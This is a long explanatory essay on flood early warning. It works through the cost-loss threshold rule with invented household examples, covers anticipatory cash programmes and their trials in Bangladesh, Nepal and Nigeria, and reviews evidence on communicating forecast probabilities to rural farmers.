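Two hypothetical households each have animals and grain worth 8,000 taka that a flood would destroy. The first lives beside the embankment and can move everything for 1,000 taka. The second has to hire a boat and pays 3,000.

| | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting (C) | 1,000 taka | 3,000 taka |
| Loss prevented (L) | 8,000 taka | 8,000 taka |
| Threshold (C/L) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
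| Average loss from staying put at a 20% forecast | 1,600 taka | 1,600 taka |
| Better choice at 20% | Move | Stay |

If forecasters give a 20% chance of flooding 100 times, about 20 floods would follow. A household that spends 1,000 taka on each move would spend 100,000 taka in total and save 160,000. A neighbouring household with just as much to lose, but which spends 3,000 taka on each move, would spend 300,000 to save the same 160,000. It should stay where it is until the forecast passes 37.5%, because below that a move costs more than it saves on average.

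The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If an overconfident model gives 40% when the true chance is 20%, the second household will move and be 1,400 taka worse off on average each time.

### One threshold for a whole village

A loudspeaker reaches both kinds of household at once. If a warning office wants the lowest total cost for the village and expects everybody to obey, it should warn when the probability exceeds the village's average C divided by its average L. With equal numbers of the two kinds of household, that threshold is 2,000 / 8,000, or 25%.

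This threshold is the best single choice for the village as a whole, but it is wrong for every family in it. When the forecast probability is 20%, the office does not warn, and each household by the embankment misses an average gain of 600 taka. When it is 30%, the office warns, and each household that needs a boat pays 3,000 taka to avoid an average loss of 2,400 taka.

The best single threshold also depends on where most households live. If nine in ten live by the embankment, it drops to 15%. The remote tenth will then get some warnings when obeying costs them more than twice what it saves. Those families may well be the poorest, and a calculation that adds up taka gives their 3,000 taka the same weight as anyone else's.

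Publishing the probability would let each household apply its own threshold. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006), a chapter of a US National Research Council report on weather forecasting, notes that this also shifts responsibility for the decision to the person receiving the forecast. It describes a dilemma for sudden dangers such as flash floods. People are more likely to act on a clear message with specific advice, and details about uncertainty may delay them. But if the warning omits those details, people who have lived through false alarms will guess at the uncertainty themselves, and may guess badly.

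### Why good warnings are often false alarms

A household benefits overall from obeying every warning if the precision of the warnings is higher than the household's C/L. The first household can therefore benefit from warnings that are wrong 85% of the time. Warnings in the invented village from the first section had a precision of 40%, which is just high enough for both households. In the village with rarer floods, the precision was 14%, which is just high enough for the first household but too low for the second.

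Whether a household should act on a warning also depends heavily on how forecasts are scored. On ten-year floods, Google's earlier river model had a precision of 32% under lenient scoring rules and 7% under strict ones. If warnings were that precise, the first household should act on them at 32%, but neither household should at 7%.

If forecasts are calibrated, the share of warnings followed by a flood equals the average forecast probability on the days when warnings went out. A false alarm ratio of 75% then means that those forecasts averaged 25%, and is not evidence of a forecasting mistake. Rare floods raise the ratio because their forecast probability seldom rises far above the warning threshold. Long lead times also raise it because forecasters can seldom be sure a week ahead.

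Waiting for more certainty can still be the worse choice. Suppose an office can warn of the same 20 floods either seven days or two days ahead. At seven days it would issue 100 warnings, 80 of them false alarms. At two days it would issue only 40, 20 of them false alarms, but by then boats cost more and there is no time to move the grain, so the first household pays 1,500 taka per warning to save 4,000 per flood. Obeying the early warnings costs it 100,000 taka and saves 160,000, a gain of 60,000. Obeying the late ones costs 60,000 and saves 80,000, a gain of 20,000.

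That calculation assumes that people keep obeying warnings after 80 false alarms. If they stop, the early system loses its advantage. A later section on trust discusses whether they do.

### Lives, wages and thieves

The rule is easy to apply to grain but much harder to apply to people. Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance of a flood, and a family that stays home through a flood has a 1 in 500 chance of losing a member. Staying then carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a death. If leaving costs 3,000 taka, it is worthwhile only if preventing one death is worth at least 30 million taka, about $245,000.

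The rule can't provide that value. An agency that inferred it from what families are able to pay would evacuate the rich at lower probabilities than the poor. It could instead set a maximum risk that anyone should have to face, and warn every household whose forecast risk exceeds it. Leaving can also be dangerous, for instance by boat at night in fast water, and that risk counts against evacuating.

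Leaving home can also cost a household wages and stolen goods. A labourer who leaves for three days may lose 1,500 taka in wages. If there is a one-in-ten chance that thieves will take 5,000 taka's worth of goods from the empty house, that adds another 500 taka on average. Together with the 1,000 taka for moving the animals, this brings the first household's cost of leaving to 3,000 taka and raises its threshold from 12.5% to 37.5%.

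Families often split up to protect both their children and their property. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), by the cash-aid charity GiveDirectly, quotes a man in Kogi state whose household moved its children to higher ground in 2024. The adults stayed behind on the water, living and cooking on rafts they had built so they could guard their property against thieves.

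Most actions protect only part of what a family owns. If the first household also has a standing crop worth 12,000 taka, a flood would cost it 20,000, but moving the animals and grain saves only 8,000. An office that divided the 1,000 taka by the total loss would get a threshold of 5% and would warn too often. Some actions cost less than they seem to because they are useful even if no flood comes, such as buying dry food that can be eaten later.

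Some households don't have the money to pay C. If a family has to borrow 1,000 taka and repay 1,500, its threshold rises from 12.5% to about 19%, and if no one will lend to it, it can't act at any probability. Idris Mollah, who farms on an island in Bangladesh's Jamuna river, said in Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* that with cash before a flood he would store food and strengthen his house. With only a forecast, he said, he would talk to his family and neighbours "and do what I can."

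The 2020 floods on the same river give some idea of how much the lack of money matters. The UN's World Food Programme sent 23,434 very poor households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. It paid only through the mobile-money company bKash, so it left out families on the same lists whose bKash accounts were missing, inactive or wrongly recorded. In *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) compared about 6,800 households that were sent the money with about 2,200 that were left out.

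| Action before the flood | Comparison group | Cash group |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved family members | 30% | 33% |
| Moved livestock | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food | 38% | 42% |

These effects are real but small. If a shortage of cash were the main reason people stayed home, two weeks' food money should have got more than three families in a hundred to leave. The money may also have worked partly as a warning. Only 60% of the comparison group said they had heard an early warning, and the cash recipients were slightly more likely to have heard one. The recipients also had slightly more schooling, and since this was not a randomised trial, hidden differences between the groups could account for part of the effects.

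### Who sets the threshold

The warning levels that government agencies supply to Google are usually based on past floods, so they do not account for what it costs a family to move. Google does not disclose its confidence threshold for phone alerts, so nobody outside the company can check how it trades off false alarms against missed events.

The people who set a threshold face different costs and losses from the villagers. A forecaster pays none of the boat fares when she warns of a flood that never comes, but she may face public anger if she misses a real flood. If she applies the rule to her own costs and losses, C is tiny and L is large, so she has reason to warn at much lower probabilities than a household would choose.

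The 1997 Red River flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows how people can blame an agency when its forecast is too low. Months ahead, the US National Weather Service had given the town two numbers, an expected river level and a lower one. Its forecasters knew how uncertain the numbers were, but residents didn't realise that the river could go much higher. The forecasts stayed several feet too low until a few days before the peak, and many people blamed the weather service for the damage. According to the National Research Council, a later study found that the actual peak was within the error expected for such a forecast. An agency can avoid such blame by stating the expected error, or by raising every forecast a little, which produces more false alarms.

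By contrast, organisations face pressure not to warn when a warning commits them to spending their own money. Before the United Nations declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, forecasters had issued increasingly serious warnings for 11 months. Aid agencies and donors mostly waited for the declaration, and nearly 260,000 people died, according to Labeille and Kirby (2026) in *The Price of Preparedness*. A donor who funds a response to a disaster that doesn't happen has to explain the spending, while other people suffer the harm caused by waiting.

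### Cash before the flood

Anticipatory cash is aid money that households receive because of a forecast, before the disaster strikes. It shifts the cost of a false alarm from the household to the donor. A family that receives 5,000 taka, spends 1,000 on moving its animals and then sees no flood is still 4,000 taka better off. Labeille and Kirby report that less than half a percent of humanitarian funding works this way.

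A donor also needs a threshold, and the cost-loss rule has to change to provide one, because cash that reaches a dry household isn't wasted. Pople and colleagues note that such payments still help poor people. But the same money could have waited for a household that really was flooded. Write E for the good done by one taka paid early to a flooded household, T for one taka paid late to a flooded household, and N for one taka paid to a household with no flood. Paying now does an average of *p* × E + (1 − *p*) × N, and waiting does T. Paying now is better when

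*p* > (T − N) / (E − N)

With invented values of 1.5 for E, 1.2 for T and 1.0 for N, the threshold is 40%. If a taka does nearly as much good in a dry village, so that N is 1.15, the threshold falls to 14%. If late cash is as good as early cash, the donor should always wait. Making the case for anticipatory cash therefore requires measuring how much more good cash does when it arrives early rather than late, and how much more it does for flooded households than for dry ones.

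*The Economics of Early Response and Resilience*, a summary published by the British government, estimates that a donor could respond early to one real crisis and two to six that never arrive for the cost of one late response. On costs alone, this gives a low threshold for acting early, a probability of crisis between 14% (one in seven) and 33% (one in three).

Agencies in South Asia generally wait for more certainty than that. They agree in advance on a trigger, which is a forecast or river level at which they release the money, usually in two stages. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the triggers that the World Food Programme used in Nepal and Bangladesh, which rely partly on the European Union's GloFAS forecasts.

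| Stage | Nepal | Bangladesh (Jamuna river) |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness: staff prepare and contact households | 70% chance, within seven days, of a flood of a size expected every two years | More than 50% chance, up to 15 days ahead, of three days at a flow expected every five years |
| Action: households receive cash | Alert from the national agency, plus either a 70% chance within three days or a river already above the trigger level | National forecast of a river 0.85 metres above the danger level, with GloFAS showing flow holding steady or rising for three days |

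The first stage relies on an uncertain long-range forecast and commits little money. The second waits for a shorter-range, more reliable forecast, and the national agency's forecasts and river gauges act as a check on the global model. The readiness trigger on the Jamuna came on 4 July 2020, and staff began telephoning families to confirm their accounts without telling them a flood was coming. The action trigger followed on 11 July, and the first payments went out on 14 July, about a week before the water peaked in most villages.

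A second stage saves money if the flood fades, but it can also hold money back when the flood comes. According to the IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, the Bangladesh Red Crescent reached the first stage of its plan for the Jamuna basin in July 2024 but not the second, and left 248,188 Swiss francs unspent. That month the World Food Programme was paying families along the same river, which stayed above the trigger level for two weeks. The Red Crescent's trigger may simply have been meant for rarer floods, though that difference would hardly have mattered to a family with water in the house. According to Clemens Gros, the Red Crescent acted in 2020 on a 50% chance of a ten-year flood, while the World Food Programme's trigger was a five-year flood.

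Gauge checks also reduce lead time. On 28 April 2026 the agencies confirmed that the trigger for flash floods in north-eastern Bangladesh had been reached at Moulvibazar. According to the World Food Programme, the gauge there was already above the seasonal danger level by then and the crop fields were under water. A World Food Programme (2026) press release states that the first cash arrived the next evening, when the peak was expected within 48 hours. Money at that point can still buy food or a boat fare, but it comes too late for an early harvest.

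Preparing to send aid before a disaster costs money even if the forecast never reaches the threshold for paying out. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, spent six months and about $112,000 registering 1,300 households in Turkana, Kenya, and monitoring drought and flood forecasts. The threshold was never met, so it paid out nothing. The preparation cost about $86 per household, roughly twice what the World Food Programme paid each family in Bangladesh in 2024.

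The Bangladeshi government has begun to pass part of the risk to insurers. For 2026 it bought cover of up to $6 million for 100,229 households in three Jamuna districts, with a separate public fund for smaller floods, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises*. The insurance and the fund both pay out when an index passes a set value. If every household qualified at once, the insurance would come to about $60 each. An index can miss a flood that harms families, and the public fund is partly meant to cover such gaps, for instance when rain rather than the river causes the damage.

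### Early cash against late cash

The best evidence comparing early and late cash is a randomised trial by Christian and colleagues from the World Bank, the World Food Programme and the University of Chicago. The World Food Programme ran the scheme being tested, so the trial isn't an independent evaluation. The team randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash at different times. Every household was on the recipient list before the flood, and within each country all received the same amount, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh.

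In Bangladesh the early cash went out from 4 July 2024, two days before the river peaked. A second group of villages received cash about a month after the peak, and a third group after two months. In Nepal the "early" cash came after the peak of 9 October 2022. Nearly half of the households in the early group had it within three days and over 90% within two weeks, while the late group waited about six weeks. The paper's abstract describes the late payments as "months later", but the gap between early and late payments was mostly four to six weeks. Ordinary flood aid from the World Food Programme often takes two or three months, so the trial may understate the benefit of replacing that aid with early cash.

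In the first survey, when only the early group had been paid, it was eating better. Its score on a standard food index was 1.1 points (2.4%) higher, and the share of households with an acceptable diet was 4.2 percentage points higher. The early group also relied 6.8% less on measures such as skipping meals. Life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and a score for anxiety and depression was 0.10 lower. In Bangladesh the early group had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more.

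Once the late group had been paid, the two groups looked alike. Late cash might have helped just as much, or the early cash might have worn off and the late cash done little. The third group in Bangladesh, still unpaid at that point, helps to separate these explanations. Early recipients still scored 2.25 points higher on the food index than the unpaid group. The newly paid group's advantage was about half as large, and the difference between the two paid groups could be due to chance. By the last survey, nearly all the differences had gone.

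The early group therefore had several better weeks and was no worse off later, which Christian and colleagues call a pure gain. In terms of the donor's rule, E is larger than T. But the gain was mainly in food, mood and borrowing. The trial found no lasting effect on assets, income, migration or planting, so there is little sign that early cash worked by helping families protect their property. The households in Nepal could hardly have used the money for that, since it came after the peak.

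In the 2020 comparison by Pople and colleagues, where the money arrived about a week before the local peak, recipients were 2.7 percentage points less likely to have lost goats, sheep or pigs than other households, 31% of which lost some. In a later survey, 29% of the comparison group recalled going a whole day without food during the flood, and the figure was about 18 points lower among recipients. Both comparisons are between households that were sent cash and households that were not, so they measure the effect of the cash, not of its timing. The Anticipation Hub reports that a separate study of the Red Crescent's cash in the same floods found no fall in borrowing, and that recipients were more likely than others to be unable to work for a long time afterwards. The Hub suggests that the payment may have been too small.

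None of these studies measured N, the value of cash when no flood comes. Christian and colleagues say that their trial doesn't test the cost of wrong forecasts, because both groups were chosen in advance and both were flooded. Pople and colleagues argue that forecasts at the Jamuna gauge are accurate enough for the benefits to outweigh the errors, but add that each new scheme would need its own calculation. The result could differ for a smaller river with poorer forecasts.

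### Nigeria, and a trial in Bangladesh

GiveDirectly's 2024 programme in Kogi is the best-known use of Google's Flood Hub forecasts to pay people before a flood. The charity registered people in advance in six flood-prone wards, which contain 53 communities. Every day, JBA, a risk-modelling firm, turned the river forecasts into flood maps. The trigger for payment was a forecast that 20% of a community's land would flood, which staff checked against residents' reports of the water level. Residents sometimes caught early flooding that the forecasts might have missed.

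GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, and the flood peaked on 21 October. Flood Hub forecasts at most seven days ahead, so none of those payments could have been based on a forecast of the peak. They must have been based on forecasts of earlier, smaller floods, or on what residents saw as the river rose. Identity checks delayed another 1,400 payments until 24 October, three days after the peak, although GiveDirectly reports in its summary that it paid all 4,600 recipients before the peak.

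All 53 communities flooded, so there were no false alarms among them. That is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it sounds, because GiveDirectly had picked the places most likely to flood, and one bad season on one river is closer to a single test than to 53. Paying everybody in those wards every year would also have produced no false alarms in 2024.

GiveDirectly reports that recipients' median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira and the share short of food fell from 97% to 7%, but it reports no comparison group. The later figures were collected after a second payment of $210, twice the size of the first, and after the flood had ended, when income and food supplies would probably have improved anyway. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures how much the cash helped, let alone how much its timing did.

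A randomised trial in Adamawa, another Nigerian state, did test timing. In 2022 the International Rescue Committee gave some farming households cash before the floods and others the same help afterwards. Every group received cash because the Committee considered withholding it unethical (International Rescue Committee, 2023). According to its *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, prolonged flooding delayed the late payments by two months, to early November, about a month before the final survey. Rest of World reports that the early group bought more farm inputs and animals, but part of that difference could be because the late group had had little time to spend its money.

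GiveDirectly planned a stronger test for Bangladesh in 2026. According to Rest of World, it would cover more than 100,000 families around Gaibandha on the Jamuna, with payments of 10,375 taka, about $85. One group would receive cash before the flood, another would receive it afterward, a third would receive only a warning, and a fourth would receive nothing. The trigger would be a Flood Hub forecast that more than half of a village would flood, checked against the national river gauges. The warning-only group would be especially useful because the comparison by Pople and colleagues can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the news that a flood is coming.

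As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that this trial took place. A related study has been under way for some time. GiveDirectly hired a survey firm, dRi, to take a household census in 23 local council areas of the Jamuna basin from 2024. *Improved Early Action Through Precise Targeting, Timely Cash and Early Warning*, from BIGD, a research institute at BRAC University in Dhaka, describes a trial with 8,000 households in three groups. All three groups receive warnings. One also receives cash before the flood, and another receives it afterward. BIGD dates the trial from 2023 to 2025 and lists its findings as "forthcoming". One of its researchers, Zizzamia, describes what seems to be the same study in *Work in progress*, but with about 20,000 households, and gives no results.

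A trial of this kind also needs a flood in the study area. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Flood in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that the July 2026 floods hit south-eastern Bangladesh hardest, followed by the north-east, and does not list the Jamuna districts among the worst-hit areas. If the river stayed below the trigger there, the families due to be paid early would have received nothing, and the researchers would have had to wait for another monsoon.

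## Stating the chance in numbers and words

An office warning of a possible flood has to decide whether to include the probability or send only a verdict such as "flood warning". The argument for including it rests on three claims. The first is that households have different stakes, so a calibrated probability serves them better than one yes-or-no message. The second is that people with no training in statistics can understand and use a probability. The third is that the number reaches them intact, whether by text message, recorded call, radio or picture. A mathematical proof supports the first claim. Hundreds of studies, most of them from rich countries, bear on the second, but very few check whether the number reaches villages intact.

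### What a yes-or-no message leaves out

Aitken and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that farmers do at least as well on average with a calibrated probability as with a yes-or-no forecast made from it, as their Proposition 1. The proof applies an idea that the American statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one source of information is a blurred copy of another, anyone who has the sharp version can produce the blurred one, but not the other way round. A person who makes good use of information will therefore never do worse, on average, with the sharp version.

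A flood warning gives less information than the forecast probability behind it. If an office warns whenever the chance of flooding exceeds 25%, a family that knows the chance can work out whether the office would have warned, but a family that hears only the warning can't tell whether the chance was 26% or 90%. Aitken and colleagues call this kind of information loss "coarsening".

The proof itself is short. Write *p* for the forecast probability, A for the action that is best for a farmer who knows *p*, and B for the action she would choose if she knew only whether there was a warning. Then, for any value of *p*,

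average payoff of A ≥ average payoff of B

because B is one of the actions she could have chosen when she knew *p*. As this holds for every forecast, it also holds for the average over all of them. The forecasts have to be calibrated because she relies on the stated probability when she picks A.

The two invented households from the previous section show where the gain comes from. The household beside the embankment pays 1,000 taka to save 8,000, so it should move when the chance of a flood is above 12.5%. Suppose the office warns above 25%, and that out of 100 forecasts without a warning, 75 gave a 5% chance and 25 gave a 20% chance. The average chance without a warning is then 8.75%, so if this household knows only that there is no warning, it should stay put every time. If it knew the probabilities, it would move on the 25 occasions when the chance was 20%. Those moves would cost 25,000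 taka in total and save about 40,000, because about five floods would follow. The household that has to hire a boat has a threshold of 37.5%, so it would stay put either way.

Professionals also differ in how much certainty they want before they act. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which German emergency managers saw a hypothetical storm forecast and said at what probability they would start to prepare. About 30% chose a probability of 50%, about 35% chose 70%, and the rest chose other values, so no single warning threshold could have suited them all.

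Proposition 1 applies only to calibrated forecasts that people understand correctly. Flood Hub's river probabilities are untested, so publishing them might help people, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it. The proposition is also no reason to drop the warning itself, since a message can contain both a warning and a probability.

### Numbers and words

Ripberger and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, reviewed research on how probabilities in risk messages affect people's decisions, intentions and behaviour. They concluded that average people can make sense of a carefully presented probability, and that it generally improves their decisions. Mylne (2023) summarised their findings for the Met Office, the British weather service, in *Communicating Probability Forecasts*. Ripberger's team had found 327 relevant studies and cited 15 as evidence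 that people decide better, trust a forecast more or understand it better when it includes a probability. Mylne had a reason to welcome this result, since his job at the Met Office is to find uses for ensemble forecasts, but he also lists many ways in which such messages go wrong.

Words such as "likely" and "possible" cause much of the confusion because people attach different numbers to them. The same person can also attach different numbers to one phrase. Someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. When Fundel and colleagues wrote, the German weather service's early warnings, issued up to 48 hours ahead, also used such words, describing strong winds as "likely" or saying that thunderstorms "may" occur.

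Ripberger and colleagues recommend putting a number next to every such word, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance) this evening". The combination helps because people who are comfortable with numbers rely on the number, while others rely more on the description and on similar events they remember. The next section covers colour codes and numbered signals, which also represent a probability.

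The evidence on whether to write "30%" or "3 in 10" is evenly split. Experts on the public understanding of statistics, such as David Spiegelhalter and Gerd Gigerenzer, have often recommended "3 in 10", particularly for medical risks, where people can easily picture ten patients. A flood forecast has no such obvious group, and a villager who hears "3 in 10" may think of ten houses or ten days. The message therefore has to name the group, for instance "out of ten forecasts like this one". According to Mylne, "30% probability" sounds mathematical and puts off some people who interpret "30% chance" correctly.

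People also respond differently depending on which outcome a message mentions. They tend to judge a forecast of a 70% chance of sun as more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain, although both describe the same day. They overestimate an event's chance when the wording stresses that it will happen and underestimate it when the wording stresses that it won't. A message can avoid favouring one side by stating both chances, such as a 30% chance that the river will pass its danger level and a 70% chance that it won't. This remedy is an inference from studies of framing, and it makes the message longer, so a warning office should test it before adopting it.

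People worry more about a moderate chance if it has risen from a low one than if it has fallen from a high one. A family that hears "30%" on Tuesday may hurry if Monday's figure was 10% and relax if it was 60%, even though Tuesday's risk is the same in both cases. An office that sends daily updates can't prevent this, but it can repeat in each message what people stand to lose at the current chance.

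### When the event, area or period is missing

In a 1980 study of weather forecasts in the United States, Murphy and colleagues found that people knew what "30% chance" meant but were unsure which event it referred to. Juanchich and Sirota (2019) argued that part of the problem was the awkward wording of the answers researchers had counted as correct. When they offered the plainer answer that 30% of computer simulations predict rain in the forecast area, the vast majority of people chose it.

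Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) report in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* that people often think a risk is greatest at the end of the stated period. A family told of a 30% chance of flooding "within three days" could conclude that the danger comes on the third day and leave its buffaloes where they are until then. The wording "at any time from tonight until Thursday night" guards against this misreading.

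Farmers also mistake the area a forecast covers, sometimes because its label is misleading. A weather website labelled a forecast with the name of Somwarpet, a town in the south Indian state of Karnataka, although it came from an airport weather station in the neighbouring state of Kerala. Farmers interviewed in the region took forecasts for a whole district or block (the unit below a district) to be for their own village. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, found both problems while preparing a forecast service for coffee growers. They also designed their experiments to allow for people who confuse the amount of rain with the chance of it. Someone reading a flood message could similarly take a bare "30%" to mean that 30% of the village will be under water.

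### Who took part in the studies

The main objection to the claim that people understand probabilities is that the evidence comes mostly from North America and Europe. Craig and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier reviews of research on how to explain risks. Seven had lead authors based in the United States and ten in Europe, although the team had also searched specifically for African work. Twelve dealt with health risks, such as drug side effects, and only a few covered weather or floods.

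Ten of the 17 reviews didn't state which countries their studies came from. The other seven all included North American studies, but only four included Asian studies and two included African studies. The number of studies from each region is even more uneven. One review drew on seven studies from the United States, five from Canada, and one each from Guatemala, India and Bolivia.

The reviews also overlap. Mylne relied heavily on Ripberger and colleagues, whose review is one of the 17 that Craig and colleagues examined. The three reviews' agreement about weather forecasts is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviews.

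Results may well differ in rural Bihar or northern Nigeria. People who left school early have had less practice with percentages, and many will hear the forecast in a second language. But farmers there plan around uncertain rain every year, often with their whole income at stake, so they may use a probability better than a city-dweller deciding whether to take an umbrella. Only tests with these farmers can show whether they do.

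### Coffee growers in Karnataka

In 2023, Surendra and colleagues ran the most detailed test in South Asia so far, in which 1,212 coffee farmers in Karnataka played two games for small sums of money. Surendra and Harigaya work for Precision Development (PxD), a non-governmental organisation that sends farming advice to phones and runs the forecast service the farmers later joined.

In the market game, a farmer advised an imaginary vendor which of two villages to visit. A tea seller earns more when it rains, so if the forecast gave a 60% chance of rain in one village and 90% in the other, the second was the better choice. In other rounds the goods sold better in dry weather, so picking the larger number was often wrong. The computer then drew the weather at random, using the forecast probability. Over five scored rounds, farmers chose the better village about 87% of the time, compared with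 50% for guessing. Widening the gap between the two probabilities by 40 percentage points raised that share by only about four points, so similar probabilities explain few of the mistakes.

In the farming game, players decided whether to irrigate their coffee or wait for rain, and whether to spread fertiliser. They made each decision once without a forecast and twice with a forecast that gave a chance of rain between 10% and 90%. In the irrigation rounds, 13% of players changed their decision when the forecast gave a 10% chance of rain. Each additional 10 percentage points in the forecast chance of rain raised that share by five to seven points. In the fertiliser rounds, the rise was only two to three points.

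The farmers could clearly tell a higher chance from a lower one and acted on the difference, but Proposition 1 requires more. In the market game, a player only had to know which of two numbers was larger. In the farming game, everyone won or lost the same five points, so the best decision changed at 50% for all players. Neither game gave one farmer a reason to act at 12.5% and another a reason to wait for 37.5%, and the main benefit the proposition promises is that farmers can act at different chances.

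The players were also better off than many people who live on flood plains. About 41% had finished higher secondary school, and 69% had access to a smartphone. Smartphones were much rarer in the Bihar villages described earlier, and many people in that state can't read.

Some of the players first watched a 13.5-minute video that explained probability with everyday examples and pictures. According to PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* (2024), they did better initially, but the improvement shrank after they had seen some forecasts fail.

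PxD then ran a second test on a real forecast service, which sent farmers a recorded call every five days. Some villages, chosen at random, heard the probability, for example "There is a 60% chance of 1 inch or more rain", and then the median rainfall. Others heard only the amount, as in "1.3 inches of rain is expected". Farmers who heard the probability were more likely to make the service their main source of forecasts, trusted it more, and had more accurate expectations of the coming rain, according to PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers*.

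This is the most useful evidence for the monsoon and flood programmes because it compares the two kinds of message among Indian farmers making real decisions. However, PxD was assessing its own service, and its summary gives no effect sizes. A related phone survey of 334 farmers by Surendra and colleagues did give figures. About 37% of farmers who received no forecasts correctly anticipated how much rain would fall in the next five days, and the share was about 15 percentage points higher among those who received forecasts. With so few farmers, that gap could be partly due to chance. The forecast group also included both farmers who received probabilities and farmers who received only amounts.

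A third test shows that extra calls to explain a probability can put people off. Between August and October 2024, farmers in some villages received six extra calls explaining that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times out of ten, not that rain is guaranteed. Their answer rate for forecast calls was about three percentage points lower, and they also answered fewer of the ordinary farming calls. Surendra and colleagues think the farmers were simply tired of calls. The explanation did make them react less strongly to false alarms, which a later section on trust covers. A half-sentence of explanation inside the forecast call might give some of the same benefit without another call.

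There is still little evidence on people who can't read. Aitken and colleagues, citing research on subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe and herders in Ethiopia and Kenya, note that understanding depends on the phrasing and the setting. Farmers do seem to want to know the odds. University of Chicago researchers who shared a local monsoon forecast with about 250 Indian villages learned that farmers liked to know how likely it was to be right, according to the university's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

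People who want to know the odds may also want advice on what to do. EPAR's *CRIFS Risk Profiles II*, a draft report from a University of Washington research group, describes a 2026 survey of about 2,000 rural households in the Indian state of Maharashtra. In one climate zone, just over 70% said they didn't want to be told what to do on their farms, yet two-thirds rated being told what to do as the most important part of the advice. In most of the state, households that had ignored weather information commonly said it came late or was hard to understand. The results are preliminary, and the questions covered all weather information, so the survey can't show whether probabilities made it harder to understand.

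### Text, voice, radio and pictures

A number helps only if it reaches the recipient. A text message preserves it exactly, and the recipient can reread it or show it to someone else, but the recipient or a helper must be able to read. A single text holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet but usually only 70 in Hindi or Bengali script. Forecasts can also get lost among other texts. The Innovation Commission describes a trial in Maharashtra in which farmers received up to a hundred messages a month with weather, prices and crop advice. The farmers didn't change their behaviour, possibly for this reason.

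A recorded call can reach someone who can't read, but that person has to pick up, listen to the end and remember the number. Farmers from the Karnataka games answered 56% of their forecast calls on average between April and October 2024. The quoted wording sensibly puts the probability in the first sentence, because some listeners will hang up early. Calls also cost more than texts. The Karnataka service would cost about 8 rupees (10 US cents) per farmer per month with 50,000 farmers, while the ministry's monsoon texts cost under half a cent per farmer for the season. But the cost per farmer falls as a service grows. In the state of Odisha, the annual cost of a voice service fell from 76 cents per farmer to under 20 cents as it grew from 1.4 million farmers to 5 million.

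Radio reaches more people than phones in many of these places. In EPAR's surveys, 72% to 82% of farmers in Nigeria and in the wettest part of Maharashtra received weather information by radio or television. Farm Radio's *How radio stations can share weather information with rural listeners* recommends spots of 15 to 60 seconds with one message in simple language. Even the shortest spot has room for a probability, since a presenter can read about 35 words in 15 seconds, and the event, place, period and chance fit into about 20. But a presenter who has to simplify may treat the percentage as technical language and turn "a 30% chance" into "floods are coming". A weather office can reduce that risk by sending stations a finished script.

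Pictures can help people who struggle with both words and numbers. An icon array is a grid of small identical drawings with some coloured in, such as ten figures with three in red. Ripberger and colleagues cite 16 studies in which icon arrays improved people's understanding of a risk or led more of them to avoid it. Doctors and epidemiologists use them often, but weather services rarely do. Results from controlled trials are more mixed. One review that Craig and colleagues examined covered 13 randomised trials of visual aids about cancer risks. Simple charts and icon arrays did better than written text in some trials and made little or no difference in others.

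For a flood, each icon should stand for a forecast. If the icons are houses, people may think that three houses in ten will flood. The picture also needs a caption, so people who can't read will need a volunteer to explain it. It can be sent on WhatsApp, but only 32% of the farmers in the Karnataka games used the app, although 69% had access to a smartphone. A painted board at the panchayat office, with ten gauges and removable red markers, would reach people without phones.

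Many villagers will hear the forecast from another person. In the Karnataka phone surveys, 79% of farmers said they shared forecasts with others. Nobody appears to have measured how often people include the probability when they share a forecast. Researchers could find out at little cost by asking message recipients' neighbours what they heard.

### India's monsoon messages

The largest attempt to send probabilities to farmers began with a pilot in 2024, when India's agriculture ministry texted 9.45 million farmers in five states. PxD helped design the messages. According to PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, 8.6 million farmers received a forecast of the season's total rainfall. In the southern state of Telangana, 850,000 farmers received a forecast, made about 40 days ahead, that gave a nine-day range for the start of the monsoon instead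 of a single date. A range shows farmers that the date is uncertain, but to weigh the risk they also need to know how often the rains start within it.

In phone surveys of 339 farmers, 89% said they wanted more forecasts and 90% found them useful for planting decisions. These figures measure whether farmers liked the messages, and Fundel and colleagues warn that people don't always prefer the kind of forecast they understand best. PxD planned to measure understanding, trust and recall in surveys of up to 23,000 farmers, but its public record of the pilot, *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, has no results yet.

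The 2025 messages went out weekly in 13 states and gave probabilities from the blended AI forecast. PxD (2025) describes several rounds of testing different messages with farmers, who also helped decide which information was worth sending. The team used focus groups, in which farmers discuss a draft together, and A/B tests, in which random groups receive different versions and researchers compare the responses. A focus group can show why a phrase confuses people, but one confident speaker can sway the others. An A/B test gives a fair comparison, but if it counts only replies or opened messages, it will favour the version that attracts attention over the one that people understand.

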